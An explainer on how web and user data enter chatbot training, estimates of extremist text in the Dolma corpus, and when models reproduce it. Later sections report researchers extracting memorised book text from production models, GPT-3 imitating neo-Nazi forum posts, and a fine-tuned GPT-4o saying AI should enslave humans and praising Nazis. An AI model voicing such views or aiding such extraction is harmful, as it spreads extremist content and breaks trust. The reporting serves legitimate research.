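# How training data shapes what chatbots say, and how user conversations become training data

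## How does text get into a chatbot, from the web and from its users?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which text should come next. Companies set the weights by training the model on text, most of it from the public web. The rest comes from books, computer code, licensed archives, paid writers, other AI models and people's conversations with chatbots. The web contains racist forums and terrorist manifestos as well as encyclopedias, which is one reason people ask what a chatbot was trained on when it produces something vile. People who type private information into chatbots also worry that their own words will become training data.

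### Predicting the next word

Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of real text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the example "Mary had a little lamb". The model starts with "Mary" and predicts the second word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual word, "had", and adjusts the model's weights so that "had" becomes a little more probable after "Mary". The model then predicts the word after "Mary had", and the process repeats across trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because each prediction is checked against the token that actually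 comes next.

Engineers call the quantity that training reduces the loss. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens it is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* includes the incomplete sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "around" 0.2 and "back" 0.1. If the text continues with "right", the loss for that token is 0.51, using natural logarithms. If it continues with "back", the loss is 2.30. An untrained model that gave 100,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.5 every time.

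Because the loss is averaged over all the training text, training pushes the model towards the proportions in that text. Suppose the sentence turns up in 100 documents, and 60 of them continue with "right", 20 with "around" and 10 with "back". The model gets the lowest average loss by giving those words probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The same is true of "The trouble with this country is ___", because the loss doesn't measure whether a continuation is true or decent. If posters on some forum finish that sentence with the name of an ethnic group three times in ten, the model lowers its loss by giving the name a probability of about 30% after text in that forum's style. After text in the style of an economics textbook, it lowers its loss by favouring other words. Pretraining therefore gives the model an ability to continue many kinds of writing, each with its own style and prejudices, more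 than a single opinion averaged over the web.

A 2017 OpenAI experiment, described by CSET, shows that a model can learn attitudes as well as style from text. The researchers trained a model only to predict product reviews, one character at a time. Part of it became extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, although they had never trained it to do so. Knowing whether a reviewer liked the product helps to predict what the reviewer will write next. Knowing a writer's politics presumably helps in the same way.

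To produce an answer, the model picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

### From crawl to release

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that find web pages and save them. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot. Both companies say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may not fetch. Many developers also use the archive of Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has saved billions of pages since 2008 and gives them away. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, written for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reported that the archive had passed 9.5 petabytes and had supplied the vast majority of the training data for the original model behind ChatGPT. The archive is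 an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of the web. Its software favours domains that many other sites link to, English dominates, and some sites block it, including Facebook and the *New York Times*. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech so that researchers can study it.

Partly for that reason, developers do not train on the raw archive but filter it into a corpus, a collection of text for training. C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a well-known extract from Common Crawl, while The Pile and Dolma combine web pages with books, code and academic papers. Filters remove duplicates, navigation menus, pornography and anything else the developer does not want. In early 2024, Baack judged the filtering of the popular public versions simplistic, with a good deal of harmful text left in. OpenAI now lists hate speech, adult content and spam among the things it removes, but does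 not explain how its filters recognise hate speech or how much of it they catch.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they also remove repeated passages to make it less likely that a model will reproduce them. Both companies thereby concede that models sometimes reproduce text they trained on, though OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of that text, and Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* makes a similar statement about Claude.

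Pretraining on the finished corpus produces a base model, which is awkward to use. It may continue a request instead of fulfilling it, and it writes text that mirrors the web, including hate speech. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then have people rate several responses to the same prompt and adjust the weights to make responses like the better-rated ones more probable. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a set of written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Post-training makes some continuations much rarer, but it does not remove the documents from which the base model learned them. Developers then test the model for safety and release it. Anthropic may use the same training text at several stages, and again for newer models.

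### What the companies disclose about the mix

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Union has been enforcing this rule since August 2026. The summaries give a fair idea of what outsiders can learn about that content.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the form. It lists as sources public datasets, material from partners, private datasets, OpenAI's own crawl, user data, work by hired professionals and synthetic text from earlier models, including GPT-5.6. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and does not give each source's share of the text. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI wrote categories instead, such as "community and general-interest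 sites". OpenAI says the crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but does not say who collected the early pages. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no datasets and describes the websites Google crawled as educational, governmental, legal and research sites.

Providers should give more detail than this on the EU form. They should list the top 10% of domains by the amount of data taken, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. They should also identify any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data in a medium such as text, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, has been checking providers' public summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39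 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated releases they had used, so nobody can look up the pages. By early December the group had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models that lacked one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, earned an A+ on both, so a detailed summary is possible, at least for a small model.

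*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 and found an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the addition of new companies. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) found the early summaries vague. Orr doubts that longer lists would help much, since they would still leave out why a company chose its sources and how its crawler decides which pages to fetch first.

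No outsider can use these summaries to check whether a particular extremist forum went into GPT-6 Astra or Gemini, or how much weight it had. Researchers who want to count extremist text have to work on the corpora they can open.

### Five routes into an answer

Text can also reach an answer without any training. When a user presses "send", the chatbot's software combines the operator's instructions (the system prompt), any saved notes about the user, any web pages or files it has fetched, and the conversation so far into one long text. The model continues that text without any change to its weights. Text can therefore reach an answer by five routes: pretraining and post-training, which change the weights, and the system prompt, retrieval and the current conversation (with any saved memory), which change only the model's input.

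The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, and it can change a model's responses without retraining or add information missing from its training data. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely addressed this by rewriting the system prompt on its website and left the retraining to future releases. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about a suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The suspension came after the model's training data ended, and according to the prompt, Claude knows of it only from that passage.

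Retrieval works similarly, except that the text comes from a search engine or a file instead of the operator. Anthropic lists pages from web search providers separately from its training sources. So a site that a company left out of its training data can still appear in an answer.

Memory features cause more confusion because they look like learning. A saved memory is a note that the service stores for one account and adds to the model's input in that person's later chats. Training is separate from both memory and chat history, so OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* has to cover all three when it describes Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's history, do not use or create memories, and are not used for training.

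Suppose someone asks a chatbot why rents have gone up, and its answer calls immigrants parasites. That language could have come through any of the five routes.

| Route | How the sentence could arise | Evidence that would point to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Many documents in the corpus made the comparison, so the model finds it probable when rents and immigration come up | The base model writes it after neutral openings, and the corpus contains many similar sentences |
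| Post-training | Raters preferred blunt or agreeable answers, or the examples never covered this kind of question | The base model seldom writes it and the finished model often does, or the rate jumps between two versions with the same base |
| System prompt | The operator told the model to be provocative | It stops when the same model runs under other instructions, or it began for all users on one day without a new model |
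| Retrieval | The model fetched a page that contained the insult and paraphrased it | The wording matches a page the chatbot opened, and it stops with search switched off |
| Conversation and memory | The user had pasted in a hostile post or asked for a character, or a saved note records a taste for such talk | It stops in a new chat with memory off |

The last two rows are the easiest to test, because any user can ask again in a fresh chat without memory or search. One answer without the sentence proves very little, since the model chooses its words partly at random. If the sentence appears once in 200 answers on average, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in twenty repeats, and a tester would need roughly 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. The system prompt is harder to rule out. Developers can often call a model directly with their own instructions, but that version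 may differ from the one in the consumer app.

If the chatbot still produces the sentence after all that, the source is in the weights, and outsiders usually can't trace it further. To tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training, they would need the base model and preferably the corpus, and the public has neither for the leading chatbots. Even an open corpus would not always settle the question, because a model can assemble a short insult from common words without having been trained on that sentence. Finding the sentence in the corpus also does not show that this copy caused the output. A long, distinctive passage that matches word for word is much better evidence. The routes can also combine, as when a fetched page supplies the insult and weak post-training fails to stop the chatbot from repeating it.

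### When a conversation can matter

A released model does not learn from a chat as it happens. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction affects later replies in that chat because it is now part of the model's input. Another user who asks the same question a minute later is using a model with the same weights as before. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. This refers to later rounds of training, not to learning during the chat.

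OpenAI collected the newest training data for GPT-6 Astra no later than 6 August 2026 and put the model on the EU market on 3 September. The company stated on the form that people's interactions with this model had not helped to train it, but that interactions with its other services had, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. A conversation with an older model in July might therefore have helped to train Astra. A conversation with Astra in October could only affect a later version, which might not have a new name, since OpenAI's summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

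Google and Anthropic train on conversations too. Google gives chats with its Gemini apps as an example of the user data it trains on. Anthropic lists chats that users submit as feedback, chats from users who have opted in, and chats flagged for breaking its usage policy. Each company selects and filters eligible chats before training on them.

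## How much extremist material is in the training data?

*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) sampled Dolma, the open corpus on which the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models, and found that roughly one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. Other researchers' estimates of the share of hateful pages in web text range from 0.2% to more than 6%, mostly because they counted different things. Outsiders cannot make the same count for the training data of GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini.

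### Earlier counts

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how Google tried to make C4 clean. Google started with Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and removed very short pages, pages that were not in English, and every page containing any word on a public list of "bad words". The Washington Post (2023) examined the remaining text with help from the Allen Institute, which had re-created the corpus. The journalists ranked about 10 million of C4's 15 million sites, the ones they could categorize, by the number of tokens each had supplied. VDARE, an anti-immigration site associated with white supremacy, ranked 993rd. The white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th, and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, ranked 378,986th. The journalists also found the word "swastika" more than 72,000 times, even though it was on the list.

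C4 made up 15% of the pretraining data for Meta's first LLaMA model, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*. A site's rank in C4 gives little idea of how much text it supplied. Gizmodo put Kiwi Farms at 0.00004% of C4's tokens, or about 70,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. The blogger Willison (2023) found his own site in 106,649th place with 189,767 tokens, so Stormfront, which ranked far higher, must have supplied more. The ranking also doesn't show how many of a site's pages promote extremism, and it misses extremist comments on ordinary sites.

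Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors over 1% of the files in a late-2020 release of Common Crawl, about 5.8 million pages. A detector trained on posts from Twitter and web forums flagged 4.02% of the pages, and a neural network trained on social media flagged 5.24%. A plain word list flagged 6.38% when a page needed at least three listed terms, 17.78% when it needed one, and 1.16% when it needed ten. The detectors flagged different pages, even though their totals were similar when the word list required three terms. The word list picked up slurs, while many of the neural network's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

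Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, which separates pages that promote hatred or violence from pages that discuss them. They had GPT-4o sort 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (another filtered extract from Common Crawl). Pages promoting hatred or violence made up 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3% of the other two. Neutral pages on the same subjects, such as news reports and histories of riots, made up 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb.

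The choice of tool can change a count even more than that. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) classed 5.75% of documents in C4 as toxic using a trained classifier, but only 0.01% using a method based on word lists. The second figure is probably so low because C4's makers had already deleted pages containing words from such a list. In The Pile, the two methods gave 8.27% and 7.67%.

More computing power makes it possible to search a whole corpus, which removes sampling error, but a search only matches words and can't show what the writer meant by them. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text and could search all of it, usually in a fraction of a second. When they searched part of an English corpus for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included both pages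 that made this claim and pages that rebutted it.

### 200,000 documents from Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore asked language models to judge whole documents. They drew 200,000 at random from Dolma and gave each one to four models, together with a definition of extremism and an instruction to answer yes or no. They repeated this for three definitions:

- The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create conditions in which others can do so.
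- J.M. Berger's book *Extremism* (2018) defines it as the belief that an in-group's success or survival can never be separated from hostile action against an out-group. Hostile action runs from verbal attacks to genocide.
- Alex Schmid's definition, from a 2013 handbook of terrorism research, is a long list of traits, including intolerance, authoritarianism, hostility to democracy and a willingness to use political violence.

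The models also received a combined prompt, which asked whether a document met any of the three definitions. A model that follows its instructions should flag more documents under the combined prompt than under any single definition, but Llama 3.3 did not. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then rechecked every flagged document against the combined definitions. In the table, the first number is how many of the 200,000 documents were flagged, and the number in brackets is how many of those GPT-4o mini confirmed.

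| Model | UK | Schmid | Berger | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 587 (225) | 1,058 (241) | 1,356 (286) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 519 (221) | 680 (233) | 373 (189) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 315 (195) | 329 (193) | 367 (208) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 (150) | 205 (157) | 301 (176) | 390 (217) |

Before the recheck, the highest count was seven times the lowest. Afterwards it was less than twice the lowest, so most of the disagreement was over documents that GPT-4o mini rejected.

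False alarms are hard to avoid when counting something so rare. Suppose 100 of the 200,000 documents are extremist or hateful. A model that wrongly flags one innocent document in a thousand will produce about 200 false alarms, twice the number of real cases. Good models make far more mistakes than that on difficult material. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media following the October 7 Attacks* (2026), Gemma 4 was the best of the models tested at recognising antisemitic posts, and it misclassified 12% of the posts it was given.

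Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Two of the right-wing documents contained open calls for violence. Another six documents were hate speech with no extremist narrative. The other 14 were four news articles, four texts that were violent or fiercely partisan but not extremist, four political discussions from outside Europe and North America that Mattheis could not judge without more context, one text that presented extreme ideas as mainstream, and one harmless text.

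The extremist texts varied. One promotes a book about South Africa since apartheid, and another is a chat log full of racial slurs. Only Mattheis coded the texts, and a second reader might have classified some of them differently. For their much larger count, Mendu and colleagues had two experts independently label each of 491 test pages and then discuss their disagreements.

None of the 30 documents was jihadist propaganda, and only one news story was about a jihadist attack. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist material more thoroughly because governments have banned the groups behind it, or that Dolma's sources contained little of it. Dolma is also almost entirely in English. The sample was also very small, with only ten extremist texts. Even if a quarter of all the extremist documents were jihadist, a random ten would include none about one time in 18.

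### How good is the estimate?

Sixteen of the 30 texts, just over half, were extremist or hateful. GPT-4o mini had confirmed roughly 200 documents, depending on the model and the definition, so Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the sample contains about 100 real cases, or one in 2,000. If hate speech is excluded and only the ten extremist texts count, the rate falls to about one in 3,000.

They put the non-code part of Dolma at about 5 billion documents. At one in every 2,000, that gives 2.5 million extremist or hateful documents. If that count is ten times too high, there are still 250,000. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a somewhat smaller version of the corpus, with 4.37 billion documents, of which 210 million are code. Those figures would lower the totals to about 2.1 million and 210,000.

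Sampling error matters less here than one might expect. For rare events, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of the count, so a count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10. If the true rate is one in 2,000, about 95% of samples of this size would contain between 80 and 120 such documents.

The hand check is the weaker part because it covered only 30 texts. Sixteen qualified, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 70%, or 72 to 140 of 200 confirmed documents. For extremist texts alone, the interval runs from 19% to 51%, or about 38 to 102 documents. A specialist could narrow these ranges in perhaps a few weeks by reading all 217 documents confirmed from Gemma's combined list, whereas a larger sample from Dolma would not narrow them.

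Neither calculation includes the documents that the models missed. Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because they had no practical way to check the more than 199,000 documents that a model had rejected. Their table suggests that the models did miss some. Under Berger's definition, GPT-4o mini confirmed 286 documents from Llama's list and only 217 from Gemma's combined list, so Gemma's combined list lacked at least 69 documents that GPT-4o mini would accept. However, the hand check is too small to establish a lower bound. The true number is probably higher than 100, but it could be lower.

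### Definitions and news reports

Berger's definition counts verbal attacks on an out-group as hostile action, so plain racist abuse can qualify. Four of the ten texts that Mattheis read for it were hate speech and only two were extremist. The UK definition requires an ideology with a political aim. Five of its ten texts were extremist and none was merely hate speech. Ten texts are too few to rank the definitions, but the larger counts also suggest that Berger's is broader. Gemma flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition and 195 under the UK one, but only 153 under both. Schmid's definition and the UK's are worded very differently but select much the same documents. GPT-4o mini confirmed 157 of Gemma's documents for Schmid and 150 for the UK, with 135 in common.

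People also disagree about how broad a definition is. The UK government describes its new wording as narrower and more precise, but Lowe, in *New UK Definition of Extremism*, argues that it covers groups and ideas that people would not normally call extremist. A developer who builds a filter on any of these definitions has to take a side in such disputes.

News is hard to classify under all of them, because a report on extremism contains much of the same language as extremism. One article in the sample describes Afghan clerics demanding the death of a man who had converted to Christianity, and it quotes their threats. The models had to judge from the text alone whether the document promoted those threats or reported them. Mendu and colleagues had the same problem with their own filter, and most of the pages it wrongly marked as harmful were reports of hateful or violent incidents. By their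 figures, neutral pages about hate and violence in FineWeb outnumbered hateful ones by about twelve to one. If a classifier mistook a tenth of those neutral pages for hateful ones, its mistakes would outnumber the hateful pages.

### Why lists of bad sites miss most of it

The simplest way to keep extremist text out of a corpus is to block the sites that publish it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's URL. Dolma's makers excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content.

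Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up the sources of the 16 extremist and hateful texts and found that nearly every one came from a different site. Two were white nationalist sites. The others included a Catholic media platform, a parody encyclopedia, an archive of email newsletters and several personal blogs. One text came from an archive of leaked extremist chats that investigative journalists had published to expose the people in them. Blocking the two white nationalist sites would have removed two of the 16 texts, and blocking the chat archive would have removed the journalists' work along with the chats.

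Most web text comes from small sites. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*, the journalists recalled that they had planned to sort C4's 1,000 largest sites by hand, until they learned that those sites held only 8% of its tokens. The other 15 million sites are too many for anyone to inspect individually.

Site blocklists work on large, notorious forums. A single entry for Kiwi Farms, for example, would have removed all of its documents from Dolma. Nikolaev and Mattheis found five in their sample, which suggests roughly 100,000 in the full dataset, though five is too few for a more exact estimate and some of the documents may not be hateful.

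### From Dolma to commercial chatbots

The documents in the sample had already passed through a hate-speech filter. Soldaini and colleagues trained a classifier to score sentences from web pages and deleted any that scored above a threshold. Their filters for hate and sexual content removed about 30% of the text at a strict threshold and 5.5% to 7.3% at a permissive one. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the team chose the permissive threshold because it needed more text. The one-in-2,000 rate therefore describes a lightly filtered corpus.

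Commercial corpora could contain more or less extremist material than Dolma. Dolma has 3 trillion tokens, and a corpus several times that size would, at the same rate, contain several times as much extremist text. But OpenAI says it removes hate speech, and its filter may be stricter than Dolma's. Dolma's web pages are in English and come from crawls up to early 2023, while the leading chatbots also learn from newer pages and from other languages, and an English corpus can't represent the extremist movements in those languages. Developers also train models on some sources several times, so a document's share of the corpus may differ from its share of the training. Nikolaev and Mattheis think most general-purpose models have probably trained on the documents found in Dolma, because so many developers use Common Crawl. That's plausible for many of the documents, but outsiders can't confirm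 it for any particular one.

About one in 2,000 documents in Dolma, or 0.05%, is extremist or hateful. If these 2.1 million documents are of average length, they contain about 1.3 billion tokens, nearly a third as many as the corpus takes from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Even if the count is ten times too high, about 130 million tokens remain. Extremist posts may be a tiny part of the corpus and still be most of the relevant text the model has learned from when a prompt resembles one. Few people write such prompts, and post-training makes hateful continuations rarer still. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove extremist text from training data or keep it alongside material that puts it in context.

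## When does a chatbot reproduce extremist material?

A model trained on extremist text may later repeat a passage word for word, write new text in the same style, or express extremist views in answer to a question that did not call for them. Word-for-word repetition depends mainly on how many copies of the passage were in the training data, while imitation of a style depends mainly on the text the user or operator gives the model. A finished chatbot seldom endorses extremist views unprompted, and the best-studied cases began when somebody changed the chatbot's training or instructions.

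### Repeating a passage word for word

Researchers measure memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and comparing what the model writes next with the original. The opening is usually 50 tokens long, and the model has to reproduce the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is around 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence, so a match is unlikely to be luck. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

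*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models trained on The Pile, on roughly 500,000 passages from that corpus. The sample deliberately included many passages that occurred hundreds of times. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with the number of copies. Making the model ten times larger raised that share by 19 percentage points. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

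Those percentages are high because the sample contained so many duplicates. The team estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile as a whole. They gave the sampled passages to GPT-2, an older model trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-Neo had therefore memorised most of the passages it completed rather than guessing them.

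Text that people copy often may also be easy to predict, so a study of existing corpora can't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated them by inserting each passage into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. They trained models of two sizes on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on the larger corpus, so the effect depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the data. Passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no detectable trace by the end, and those from the last quarter left the strongest.

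The team's results also depend on the test. When a Wikipedia passage appeared four times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model gave it a measurably higher probability but was no better at writing it out. That ability began to appear at 16 copies.

### What counts as proof

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much short matches overstate memorisation. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with a public corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from after. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the older passages. The comparable rate for the newer passages, which it can't have memorised, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having seen it. With 50 tokens, the rate for older passages fell to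 0.74%, and the rate for newer ones was close to zero.

Chatbots also produce a good deal of borrowed wording in ordinary use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and found that up to 15% of the resulting text overlapped with snippets from the web. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less. Some of the overlap is presumably stock phrasing, which a model could have learned from thousands of pages.

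Models memorise much more of some works than of others, so averages can mislead. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from the whole book collection. Yet it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel, and it could write out nearly all of the *Harry Potter* novel from the first few words. It could reproduce less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel.

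Post-training makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered near-verbatim book text from all four commercial models they tested. Two of the models complied with a direct request, but most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less.

A model may also have memorised a passage that it will almost never produce. If the probability of a passage is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The 2026 paper on extractable memorisation counts a passage as memorised if the model gives it a far higher probability than it gives to comparable prose it has never trained on. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But some of those passages are so improbable that no one could make enough attempts to see them. Within 100,000 attempts per passage,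 a tester could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word.

### A manifesto and a forum post

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about one document in 2,000 in Dolma is extremist or hateful. They worry that models memorise so readily that even a little extremist text could reach users, including children. Models are unlikely to reproduce most of the documents they counted word for word, because a forum post usually exists in one copy, or a handful if other sites archived the thread. In the *Hubble* experiment, models began to write out Wikipedia passages at around 16 copies in 100 billion tokens. If only relative frequency mattered, that would correspond to 1,600 copies in 10 trillion tokens, the minimum size of GPT-6 Astra's training text according to OpenAI. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, so the threshold for a commercial model is probably lower, but a single post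 would still fall far short of it.

Supporters repost the manifesto of a notorious mass murderer, archives keep it, and journalists, courts and scholars quote it. Quotation alone can be enough for a model to memorize a passage. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet when Cooper and colleagues tested it on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could continue a few passages. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very likely learned from other sources. A developer who blocked every site that hosts a manifesto would probably still train the model on its most quoted sentences, because news reports contain them. The model would be much less likely to memorize the passages that nobody quotes.

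These studies used novels, encyclopedia entries and biographies, so applying their findings to manifestos is an inference. OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove repeated passages. This would lower the number of copies, but it works less well when each copy sits inside a different article. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorised some passages even when they had only a few duplicates.

The need for a prefix also limits the practical danger, because a tester who supplies the first 450 tokens of a manifesto already has the manifesto. Word-for-word repetition poses the most risk to people who don't have the text and ask for it by name, but post-training usually teaches commercial chatbots to refuse such requests.

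### Writing in the same style

A model that can't recite a single post from a forum may still be able to write new ones in the same style.

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested how well GPT-3 imitated extremist writing soon after OpenAI released it. They worked at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute in California. In 2019 the centre had to train GPT-2, the previous model, for a further 10 to 12 hours on real manifestos before it wrote convincing ones, and everything that version then wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed no extra training. When given a sample of a neo-Nazi forum thread, it continued the conversation in the voices of several users. It also wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

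The same model, GPT-3, answered plain questions soberly. When asked whether QAnon, the anonymous figure behind an American conspiracy theory, was really a military intelligence official, it replied that there was no evidence for it. When McGuffie and Newhouse put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same question, GPT-3 replied that QAnon was a senior government insider. The model's weights were the same both times. GPT-3 had learned how both reference works and believers describe QAnon, and the opening text determined which description it continued.

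McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so they are less likely to have picked rare successes. But they didn't count how often the imitation failed or test whether anyone found the text persuasive.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text. The team took about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue each one 25 times. An automatic scorer flagged continuations as toxic if they were, roughly, rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. At least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations was toxic for nearly nine in ten toxic openings and about half of the harmless ones. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, the rate for those openings would be a little under 3% per continuation. Much of the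 flagged text was swearing or sexual language, so the rate for extremist text would be far lower.

Because of post-training, a chatbot now treats such an opening as a message to answer, not a document to continue, and may object to it, ask what the user wants or decline. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and included an early comparison of its toxicity with GPT-3's. When the instructions asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because training it to follow instructions had also made it better at following bad ones. Developers have since put much more effort into teaching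 models to refuse.

A few posts in a conversation can make up for much of what a model didn't learn about a movement's language in training. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and from Incels, a misogynist forum, and tested how well language models understood the slang. Meta's Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms without any examples, and 90.3% when its input included ten posts containing the term. The team suggests that the low initial score may be partly due to developers removing toxic text before training. The improvement from examples is useful to forum moderators, but it also means that a chatbot reading a hostile thread has the material it needs to reply in similar language.

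### Views that nobody asked for

A chatbot can produce extremist material because a user asks for it, for example by requesting a racist pastiche. It can also happen without such a request: researchers were surprised when a model began to praise Nazis after extra training on computer code.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, gave harmful advice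 and praised Nazi ideology.

The team asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

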